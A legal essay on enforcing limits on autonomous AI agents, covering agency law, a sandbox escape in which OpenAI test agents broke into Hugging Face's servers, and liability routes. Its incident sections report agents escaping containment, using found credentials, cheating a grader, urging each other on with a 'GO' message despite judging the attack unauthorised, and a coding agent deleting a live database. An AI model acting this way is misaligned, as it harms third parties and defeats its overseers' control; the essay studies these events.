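# Enforcing legal limits on autonomous AI systems that exceed their authority

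## What it means for an AI system to exceed its authority

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or buying goods, to reach a goal someone has given it. The agent exceeds its authority when it does something that the person it acts for, the owner of a service it uses, or the law does not allow. Courts have dealt with this problem in people for centuries through agency law, the rules on what follows when one person acts for another. Those rules assume that the agent has money to lose and can answer in court, which is not true of software. Legal limits on AI agents therefore have to work through the developer that builds the system, the deployer that puts it to use, the regulators and judges with power over both, or bounds built into the system.

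Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to buy her a concert ticket for at most $75, and the agent buys one for $125. She is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The ticket seller is the third party, who deals with the agent and normally cannot see its instructions. She never agreed to pay $125, but the order looked normal to the seller. Agents already make mistakes of this sort. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. As of October 2025, courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

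### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Actual authority is what the principal has told the agent it may do, including what the agent can reasonably infer from that. The standard American statement is in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting it, explains that the agent must reasonably believe when it acts, based on the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants the act done (DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*).

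The inferred part of an agent's authority is called implied authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates it with an assistant who receives a document at 3 p.m. and must get it to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The boss takes a phone call before the assistant can ask any questions. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. This was probably within the assistant's authority, since the job was urgent and the boss had set no price limit. An instruction to spend at most $75 on a ticket leaves much less to infer. One could argue about whether it allows a $72 ticket with a $5 booking fee, but hardly about whether it allows spending $125.

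Apparent authority is authority that outsiders reasonably believe the agent has because of something the principal said or did. DeMott illustrates its limits with two American cases. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a record company had told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to the takings of each recital, but the agent promised them ordinary fees. The court held the company to the promise because singers had no reason to suspect a restriction unheard of in their trade. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a man with an e-mail address at Recovery Express's domain bought scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. Recovery Express was not liable, because an e-mail address shows some connection with a firm but not authority to buy railcars for it.

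The buyer's $75 ceiling seems similar to the Edison company's private instruction, and American card rules may lead to the same result. A card payment counts as authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from another law firm, Goodwin, this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeded its actual authority. The buyer could still dispute goods that she does not accept, and the merchant would usually bear that loss. However, Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that a court might find that a customer ratified an unauthorised purchase by approving it afterwards. If the buyer went to the concert, that would be good evidence of ratification.

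### What overstepping costs a person, and why a program is different

If the agent had been human, it would owe the buyer $50. Riedl and Desai describe a nearly identical case, in which an agent with a $100 limit runs up a $150 bill and has to cover the difference. According to Desai and Riedl, an agent can also lose reimbursement and pay already earned, become personally liable on the contract, and may face punitive damages for disloyalty or even criminal penalties. The seller has a claim too, because agency law treats an agent as guaranteeing to outsiders that it has the authority it acts on. A human agent therefore has reasons to stay within its authority, and the people it harms have someone to collect from.

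None of this works on a program, which owns nothing and is not a legal person. A legal person is a human or organisation that can hold rights and duties, sue and be sued. DeMott concluded in 2006 that under agency law a so-called electronic agent is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, and not an agent. If it malfunctions in ways that nobody foresaw, the user still bears the consequences.

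In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) disputes part of this picture, arguing that descriptions of software as a machine that merely responds to its programming are out of date because AI agents can now withhold information strategically and deceive people. This is a good objection to the typewriter as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't affect the legal point, because something can behave unpredictably and still be a thing in law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that, whatever their legal status, AI agents that act in the world will in practice either comply with the law or violate it. We can therefore ask whether a system exceeded its authority before asking who is responsible for it.

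### Four limits an AI system can breach

Paying $125 for the ticket breaches the principal's instructions but breaks no law, and the seller may welcome the sale. Instructions also imply limits they don't state. Desai and Riedl imagine an agent with a $450 budget for a phonograph that buys one for $350 while an identical model is on sale for $300, because the company behind the agent earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The agent kept to the budget, but a human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests first.

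Three other limits come from sources other than the principal. The first is a third party's permission, which determines what outsiders may do with its property. A ticket site may bar automated buyers, and a company may close its network to outsiders, which was the limit at issue in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second is general law, which binds everyone. An agent that lies to a seller about who will pay may be doing something that would be fraud if a human did it. The third is the conditions of a licence, which bind whoever holds it. If a driverless taxi's permit covers only certain streets, a trip beyond them is a breach, even if the ride is safe and the passenger wanted it.

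Complying with one of these limits does not excuse breaching another. A principal cannot authorise a crime, and it is unsettled how far a user's consent can authorise an agent to access someone else's website. A 2026 commentary in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, argues that an agent following its user's directions should presumptively inherit the user's authorisation, until the company providing the agent starts using the session for its own purposes. Below, an act is "outside established principles" if it breaches any of these four limits: the principal's instructions, a third party's permission, a general law or the conditions of a licence.

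### Grounds of liability and the timing of controls

Since the program cannot pay damages, an injured person needs a legal ground for holding someone else responsible. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A deployer who gave an agent an unlimited credit card and never looked at the bills might be negligent. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for harm an employee causes at work.

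Most serious crimes require intent, a state of mind such as purpose or knowledge, and Kolt notes that it is unclear how anyone would establish what an AI agent "knows". An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It can halt ongoing conduct, whereas damages only compensate for harm already done.

Controls also differ in when they take effect. A $75 ceiling on the buyer's card would block the $125 charge before any money moves. Such a ceiling is a hard limit, which applies automatically whatever the system's reasons for acting. Permits also work before the act, and so would law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. An alert on the buyer's phone works during the purchase, if she sees it in time to cancel. Refunds, damages and fines come after the act.

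Desai and Riedl think automatic controls can constrain software more tightly than the law constrains people. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent for any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a copy that competing pricing programs have driven up to $24 million and tries to buy it, but the card company declines the charge. For smaller sums, Desai and Riedl point to spending alerts and to chargebacks, in which a card company reverses a payment.

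This argument is persuasive for the $24 million book but less so for the ticket. A card company knows the buyer's credit limit, but it doesn't know about her $75 limit unless she or the agent's developer has entered it somewhere the payment system can enforce it. The argument also depends on the agent having to pass a checkpoint. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that some agents now run on the user's own computer and can execute any command a person could type, which bypasses some of the barriers they rely on.

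### Why exploratory systems are hard to limit

Limiting an exploratory system, whose task is to find solutions its makers cannot specify in advance, is harder than capping a price because there is no comparable number to cap. Kolt's running example is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves the platform, goods, customers and acceptable sales methods unspecified.

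The limits of an AI system's authority could be written as a list of permitted acts or a list of forbidden ones. Riedl and Desai consider a complete list of either kind impractical, if not impossible, for any sufficiently complex system in a sufficiently complex environment. A system restricted to listed acts would find only what its makers had already thought of, so there would be little point in running it. A list of forbidden acts leaves everything else open, including wrongs its author did not foresee.

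Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, is evidence that AI systems find these gaps. Desai and Riedl borrow an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook: a chess program whose only goal is to win, and which can act beyond the board, might distract its opponent, make illegal moves or grab extra computing power, all of which serve the goal as written. Greater ability can make the problem worse. Kolt cites work by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that more capable agents often scored higher than less capable ones on the specified reward but lower on what the designers wanted. If developers add a prohibition each time someone discovers a gap, systems are therefore likely to find new gaps before developers can close them.

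Agency law deals with incomplete instructions through general duties rather than lists. The agent must interpret the instructions reasonably, put the principal's interests first and, in some circumstances, go back and ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, which would make them more likely to seek clarification. But Desai and Riedl observe that an agent that asks for confirmation at every step frustrates a user who wanted to delegate the job. The duty to interpret instructions reasonably is also backed by sanctions when the agent is human.

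### Kolt's argument: incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt argues that the three usual ways of controlling human agents may each work less well on AI agents. Incentives, such as a share of the profits or the threat of a penalty, work mainly before the agent acts, by appealing to a manager's self-interest. An AI agent does not care about money by default. A developer might be able to make it care, but an agent with its own finances to protect would have the kind of conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong fault. They are meant to correct bad motives, such as a disloyal executive's, but an AI agent that fails at an unfamiliar task may simply lack the competence, which a bonus cannot supply.

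Monitoring an agent as it works has never been complete, even with human agents, because principals often hire agents for expertise they lack. AI agents may act too fast and in too many places for anyone to follow, and in ways an overseer would not expect. Other AI systems could monitor them, but those systems are open to the same failures. Even if monitoring were perfect, someone would still have to act on the problems it identified.

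After an agent exceeds its authority, the principal can dismiss it, seek legal penalties or rely on damage to its reputation. Shutting down an AI agent may disrupt important work that depends on it, and some agents may resist. Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter a system that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. Training it to value its freedom, so that losing it would be a penalty, would also give it a reason to resist shutdown.

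Kolt claims only that these tools *might* fail, and much of the argument about incentives and enforcement concerns penalties aimed at the software. A fine on the deployer can still change its behavior. Kolt accepts this and makes liability one of three principles for governing AI agents, and Desai and Riedl also want the companies behind the agents to be responsible for them. But *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding the human principal liable deters nothing when nobody had a practical way to prevent the harm.

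*How to Count AIs* proposes placing AI agents inside "A-corps", legal entities with limited liability. Desai and Riedl warn against moves in this direction because the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to limit their own liability for what it does. *How to Count AIs* replies to this kind of worry that limited liability is not zero liability, and that lawmakers could increase the owners' liability, even making it unlimited, if experience showed that they had too little at stake.

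## The break-in at Hugging Face: was it a crime?

In July 2026, AI agents left the isolated computer environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A human hacker who did the same would have committed a federal crime in the United States. But the main US hacking law punishes only intentional access, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted the intrusion or knew of it as it happened. On those facts, probably nobody committed that crime, though no court has ruled on the question.

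### The intrusion

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well an AI system can attack software. In each task, the agent must exploit a flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model the company did not intend to release accounted for most of the activity, and its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

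Agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Two days later one of them found working Hugging Face account credentials exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into the company's own servers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 production servers, collected credentials, copied some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a 731-megabyte file of private test material from a Hugging Face user's account. Agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored credentials and other files in an account belonging to a customer of another firm, which OpenAI does not name.

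Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but it did not yet know which model was behind it (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI connected the breach to one of its models on 20 July, after an alert about strange activity inside its network, and disclosed this the next day.

The difficulty of the test explains much of what the agents did. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Yet 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. The agents were exploratory systems, since OpenAI had asked them for solutions that it may not have had. They rarely gave up. Many had already obtained the flag by cheating but wrongly believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking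 Hugging Face for days, although this could not have improved their scores.

Some of the agents recognised that the attack might be unauthorised. One wrote in its reasoning that it was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then carried on to get the solution. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. Under agency law the message was not authorisation, because it came from another agent and not from OpenAI, their principal. A few agents refused to take part. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 joined the attack even though they realised that it was out of scope.

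OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, another AI developer, to review its own security tests. Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had got into the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration error. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but some of the test environments were connected.

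### The hacking law, element by element

OpenAI's agents breached at least two of the limits on their authority when they went beyond their assigned task and entered Hugging Face's systems without its permission. Whether anyone also committed a crime depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal statute against hacking. Its broadest offence, in section 1030(a)(2), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and thereby obtains information from a protected computer.

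Most of these elements are easy to establish. Protected computers include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically every machine on the internet. The agents obtained information when they copied the private repositories. Running commands on a company's servers is access on any reading, although lawyers disagree about what counts as access when an AI agent logs in to a website with its user's consent (the issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*). Hugging Face had not authorised the agents' access. The exposed credentials don't change this, just as finding a lost key doesn't entitle someone to enter the house.

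The remaining terms are "whoever" and "intentionally". In federal statutes "whoever" normally covers companies as well as individuals, but it does not cover software. A prosecutor could therefore charge OpenAI but not its model, and would have to prove that the company or someone who works there acted intentionally. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said in an interview for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is not enough for a crime, because the law requires that a person do it knowingly.

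The Act's other offences don't avoid the difficulty. Section 1030(a)(4) adds an intent to defraud. Section 1030(a)(5) concerns damage, meaning harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and it comes in three versions:

| Section | What the defendant must do | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | knowingly cause the transmission of code or commands | intent |
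| 1030(a)(5)(B) | intentionally access a computer without authorisation | recklessness |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | intentionally access a computer without authorisation | none, but there must be both damage and loss |

As of August 2026, according to Cohen and colleagues, no court had addressed how to measure intent when an AI system rather than a person causes an intrusion. A prosecutor would have to choose among a few legal theories, none designed for this situation.

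### Treating the model's purpose as the company's

American federal law makes it fairly easy to convict a company. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), courts have held that a company can commit a crime through an employee who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Forbidding the conduct is not a complete defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to take business away from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. This violated company policy and his manager's instructions, but the appeal court upheld Hilton's conviction.

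If OpenAI's agents had been employees, the company could not have escaped liability just by pointing out that it had told them to stay inside the test. But the rule attributes one legal person's guilty state of mind to another. A model is not a legal person, and DeMott compares it to an instrument like a typewriter, so there is no guilty mind to attribute to the company. The requirement of a benefit to the company is also hard to meet, because OpenAI was running the test to measure what its models could do, and agents that cheat make the measurement worthless.

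A judge could extend the rule to software, which might be a modest change for civil liability. But in criminal cases, American courts resolve serious doubts about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour, so this theory probably fails until Congress changes the law.

### Treating the model as an instrument

The typewriter comparison suggests focusing instead on the person who used the agent. Someone who sends a small child to steal a wallet is guilty of the theft, even though the child is not. Section 2(b) of the federal criminal code applies this rule to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if that person had done it directly. The rule suits AI agents because it applies whether or not the instrument has a mind. A thief who told an agent to break into Hugging Face would be guilty even if the agent had worked out every step itself.

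The rule does require a human who intended the crime. OpenAI's staff told their models to hack, but the targets were practice programs the company had set up for the purpose. Intending to enter a computer you are allowed to enter does not satisfy the Act's intent requirement.

Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991) as a guide. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not wanted to crash anything, and nobody directed the program after its release. The appeals court upheld his conviction, reading the statute as it then stood to require intent to access the computers but not intent to harm them. The case helps prosecutors because it shows that a person can be guilty of what a program does unsupervised. But Morris wrote his program to get into computers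 he had no permission to use, whereas OpenAI had tried, badly, to keep its agents away from outside computers.

*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which they also cite, has the same weakness as a precedent. Porsche sent a software update to its customers' cars, and the update caused unintended damage. The court held that a customer had adequately alleged intent, but Porsche had at least chosen to access those cars, while nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

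On 2 June 2026, a few weeks before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the hacking law against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", including people who employ AI agents to obtain data for criminal purposes. Under the instrument theory, the law already covered these people. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but cannot remove an element from a crime, and the word "illegally" leaves the intent requirement unchanged. Cohen and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the order's effect when they conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

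### Recklessness by the staff

A more promising argument for a prosecutor concerns what OpenAI's staff knew. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Cohen and colleagues think a company could plausibly be reckless if it sets a highly capable model to attack software, deliberately disables the safeguards and leaves even a restricted route to the internet. They add that a documented risk assessment can be an effective defence, which suggests that a case would depend heavily on the company's internal files.

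OpenAI has already published some of that record in its own case. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were probing the research network, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and closed the routes they knew about. They let the tests resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

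The safeguards OpenAI left out look important in hindsight. The company already used automatic monitors to read many of its models' written reasoning, but not in these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test.

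Several points favour the defence. The agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. The managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so the company's knowledge was scattered among people who had not put it together. Testing a model without its safeguards also has a good purpose, since a developer that never does so won't know how dangerous the model is. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference matters because someone who ignores a warning may be reckless, but someone who misses it is at most negligent.

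Even if a jury found the staff reckless, the charge would still fail, because recklessness in section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies only to the *damage*. The access that causes the damage must still be intentional, a requirement that Cohen and colleagues do not address in their argument. Proof that OpenAI carelessly let its agents escape, or even knowingly risked their escape, would not show that anyone intended them to enter Hugging Face. Such proof could matter a great deal in a civil claim for negligence.

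A prosecutor might try to close the gap with wilful blindness, the rule that people cannot escape a charge by deliberately avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The decision not to stop the run on 27 June hurts OpenAI's case most. But staff investigated that alert and the later outage and tried to shut the agents out, which is hard to describe as deliberate avoidance.

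This defence gets weaker with repeated incidents. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company with that history that ran the same test again, without adding the missing safeguards, would find it harder to say that it had not expected a break-in. If it had been nearly certain that one would happen, that expectation could be difficult to distinguish from intent.

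### Inferring intent from what the agents did

Juries cannot observe a human defendant's purpose directly, so they infer it from conduct. A court could do the same with an AI system by asking whether it pursued a goal persistently, adapted when blocked and understood what it was doing. By that standard the evidence against many of these agents is good. They looked for credentials, used them to get further in and discussed whether they were allowed to. Wanting to pass a test rather than hurt Hugging Face would not excuse them, because the basic offence requires only intentional access without authorisation.

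The evidence differs from agent to agent. If the agent that paused until it read "GO" were human, it might say that it honestly thought it had permission. The agents that walked away did nothing wrong. Anthropic's incidents would also differ, because a model whose developer has told it that it has no internet access has some reason to treat every machine it reaches as part of the exercise. A person under that impression would probably lack the intent to enter someone else's computer.

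Even where the inference is sound, it shows only that an agent had a purpose, so the prosecutor must still argue that the agent's purpose should count as OpenAI's. Treating transcripts of an agent's reasoning as the developer's confession would also give developers a reason to record less of that reasoning. Developers' safety monitors read those same transcripts, and most of what outsiders know about these agents' reasoning comes from transcripts that OpenAI recorded and chose to publish or share.

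### The same facts under British law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would probably lead to the same result, if the case had enough connection to the UK. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI had Hugging Face in mind. But the section explicitly requires knowledge, and the access OpenAI's staff had in mind was to their own practice targets.

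Section 3 of the British Act resembles the American damage offence. It covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but again only if they know the act is unauthorised. English law attributes crimes to companies mainly through their senior people, which is narrower than the American rule about employees. Neither country's statute has an offence that directly covers a developer who carelessly lets a system break into other people's computers.

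### Enforcement up to December 2026

In its public response, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and for the release of details about the attack so that others could study it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, made the requests in a meeting with OpenAI executives, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment.

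State attorneys general moved faster than federal officials. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand by 15 states. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that the states directed OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, including those on its agents' use of other accounts and services. The request is modest, but any case about recklessness would depend on internal messages from May and June.

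On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence. One of its sixteen requests asks OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a safety concern about any model test, with no date limit, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out. The answers could show who warned of the danger and who heard the warnings. The request could also discourage employees from speaking up in future if they expect a prosecutor to get their names. The Attorney General issued the subpoena under section 8-19-9 of the state code, which is part of Alabama's law on deceptive trade practices, not its criminal law.

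California opened an investigation in September and announced its own subpoena on 1 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware's Department of Justice then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The department had approved the company's for-profit restructuring a year earlier.

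The reported steps in Washington have been inquiries. Senator Josh Hawley opened one in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Duball notes reports at the end of that month that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, was likely to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers. None of these is a criminal charge, although the June order gave priority to hacking with AI.

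California filed the first government lawsuit over the intrusion, a civil suit against OpenAI, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. A private suit filed some weeks earlier also asks a court to prevent further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community at large. Neither requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. The state wants civil penalties. It also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

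California and OpenAI disagree about how open the company has been. The Attorney General says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted correspondence, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

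## Who pays when no person intended the harm

People harmed by an AI agent can often sue without proving that anyone meant to harm them, but in the United States they usually have to prove that a developer or deployer was careless. If everyone took reasonable care, the victim probably bears the loss, and a victim who is also a customer may have signed away most of the claim. Bills in Congress would make developers pay more often. New EU rules due in December 2026 will make it easier to claim, but only for private individuals.

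The intrusion at Hugging Face harmed an outsider that had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was a customer harmed by an agent it was using. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in late April 2026 a Cursor coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, hit a credential problem while working on a test copy of PocketOS's systems. The agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database, and the backups were lost too. This took about nine seconds and required no human confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated.

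### The outsider's claims

Hugging Face's best claim would be negligence. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Showing that kind of loss could be difficult because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, and the cost of investigating a break-in and replacing credentials may count as purely financial. Hugging Face could reply that the agents interfered with its servers, which are its property.

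Carelessness is also hard to prove. In *The Case for AI Liability*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) expects courts to ask only whether an AI company followed well-established safety practices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a laboratory should have built such a capable model.

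The victim must then prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. Hugging Face has unusually good evidence of this, because OpenAI itself thinks the monitors it left out would have raised the alarm in time. Most victims would have less evidence, since the developer holds the records.

Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, argues that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a driverless car runs a red light. An AI agent inside a stranger's servers seems similar, but the inference holds only if such events normally result from carelessness. A developer whose agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw would dispute that.

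Negligence also covers only foreseeable harm. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a developer cannot predict which series of steps an agent will choose. Lior answers by defining the risk more generally. Even if nobody could have predicted this particular break-in, it is well known that agents sometimes ignore their instructions. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide blame among several parties. Lior's position should get easier to defend as incidents accumulate. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may already treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

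Product liability seems to avoid these problems because it holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and bystanders can use it as well as buyers. But an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and it may not count as a product. American courts also usually expect plaintiffs who allege a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) adds that product liability covers only damage to health and property, and that some risks emerge only after an AI system is on the market.

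The other two routes, contract and vicarious liability, are mostly unavailable. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI about the test. Vicarious liability holds a company responsible for a wrong committed by someone else, and software cannot legally commit a wrong. The federal hacking statute lets victims sue, but they must show a violation, which again raises the problem of intent.

### The customer's claims

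PocketOS is in almost the opposite position, because its main obstacle is likely to be the contract. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and exclude liability for lost data and profits. Under such a cap, a customer paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, even if losing its database cost it $1 million. Courts generally enforce these terms between businesses, although many states make an exception for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

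PocketOS could not easily avoid the cap by suing for negligence, because courts often hold customers to their contracts when a product's failure causes only financial loss. The defendants could also argue that PocketOS was at fault for leaving a powerful credential where the agent could find it. Brinsa observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. The cloud provider's platform allowed the deletion without a second step, so Cursor, Anthropic and the cloud provider could each blame the others as well as PocketOS.

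American courts have differed on whether lost data counts, in a product liability claim, as damaged property or just a financial loss. PocketOS might instead argue that the vendors failed to warn it. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts claims that vendors did not adequately disclose the risks of autonomous operation. The vendors could answer that PocketOS wrote safety rules because it knew the agent might do something destructive.

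Vicarious liability would make matters worse for PocketOS because it makes principals answer for their agents. The agent was working for PocketOS, so the rule could leave the company liable to its customers, the car rental businesses, and would not give it anyone to sue.

### Weil's comparison with an employee

If an OpenAI employee who was told to get the best possible score on a security test broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers, that would be a tort, a civil wrong that the victim can sue over. OpenAI would also have to pay if the break-in fell within the scope of the job, even if its managers had been careful. When an AI agent does the same thing, Hugging Face has to prove that OpenAI was careless. Weil thinks this difference is indefensible. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law"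 (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

In Weil's main example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent chooses phishing and identity theft as the easiest way to do so, and it hides the fraud so well that a careful user would neither prevent nor discover it. The victims cannot recover damages from the user, who did nothing wrong. To recover them from the developer, they must identify a specific precaution that would have stopped the agent, and there may not be one.

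Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would close this gap. The developer would have to pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, a developer escapes liability if the system met the standard of care that applies to humans doing the same task, and the bill protects only people who were not using the system. It could therefore help a company like Hugging Face but not one like PocketOS.

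Weil also argues for a broader rule. American law already imposes strict liability for a few activities that remain dangerous however carefully they are done, such as blasting. According to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Weil would extend this liability to developing the most advanced AI, putting it in the same class as keeping wild animals. A developer would then pay for the harm its system caused even if nobody could identify a precaution it had failed to take.

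Strict liability would also remove a bad incentive. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post about the Hugging Face intrusion, points out that negligence rules can discourage companies from studying their own models. A developer that measures a risk and goes ahead anyway has produced evidence against itself. Under strict liability, it would pay whether or not it had measured the risk, so it would no longer have this reason to avoid measuring it.

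Courts are unlikely to adopt the broad rule without legislation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful probably won't impose strict liability on its makers.

### Judging agents by what they do

Some torts depend on the defendant's state of mind, which is a problem when the wrongdoer is a program. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom and had not reviewed the post. Yao uses this case to ask who is responsible when no human reads harmful words before they are published. If the post was false, a defamation claim would normally depend partly on what its author knew or should have known.

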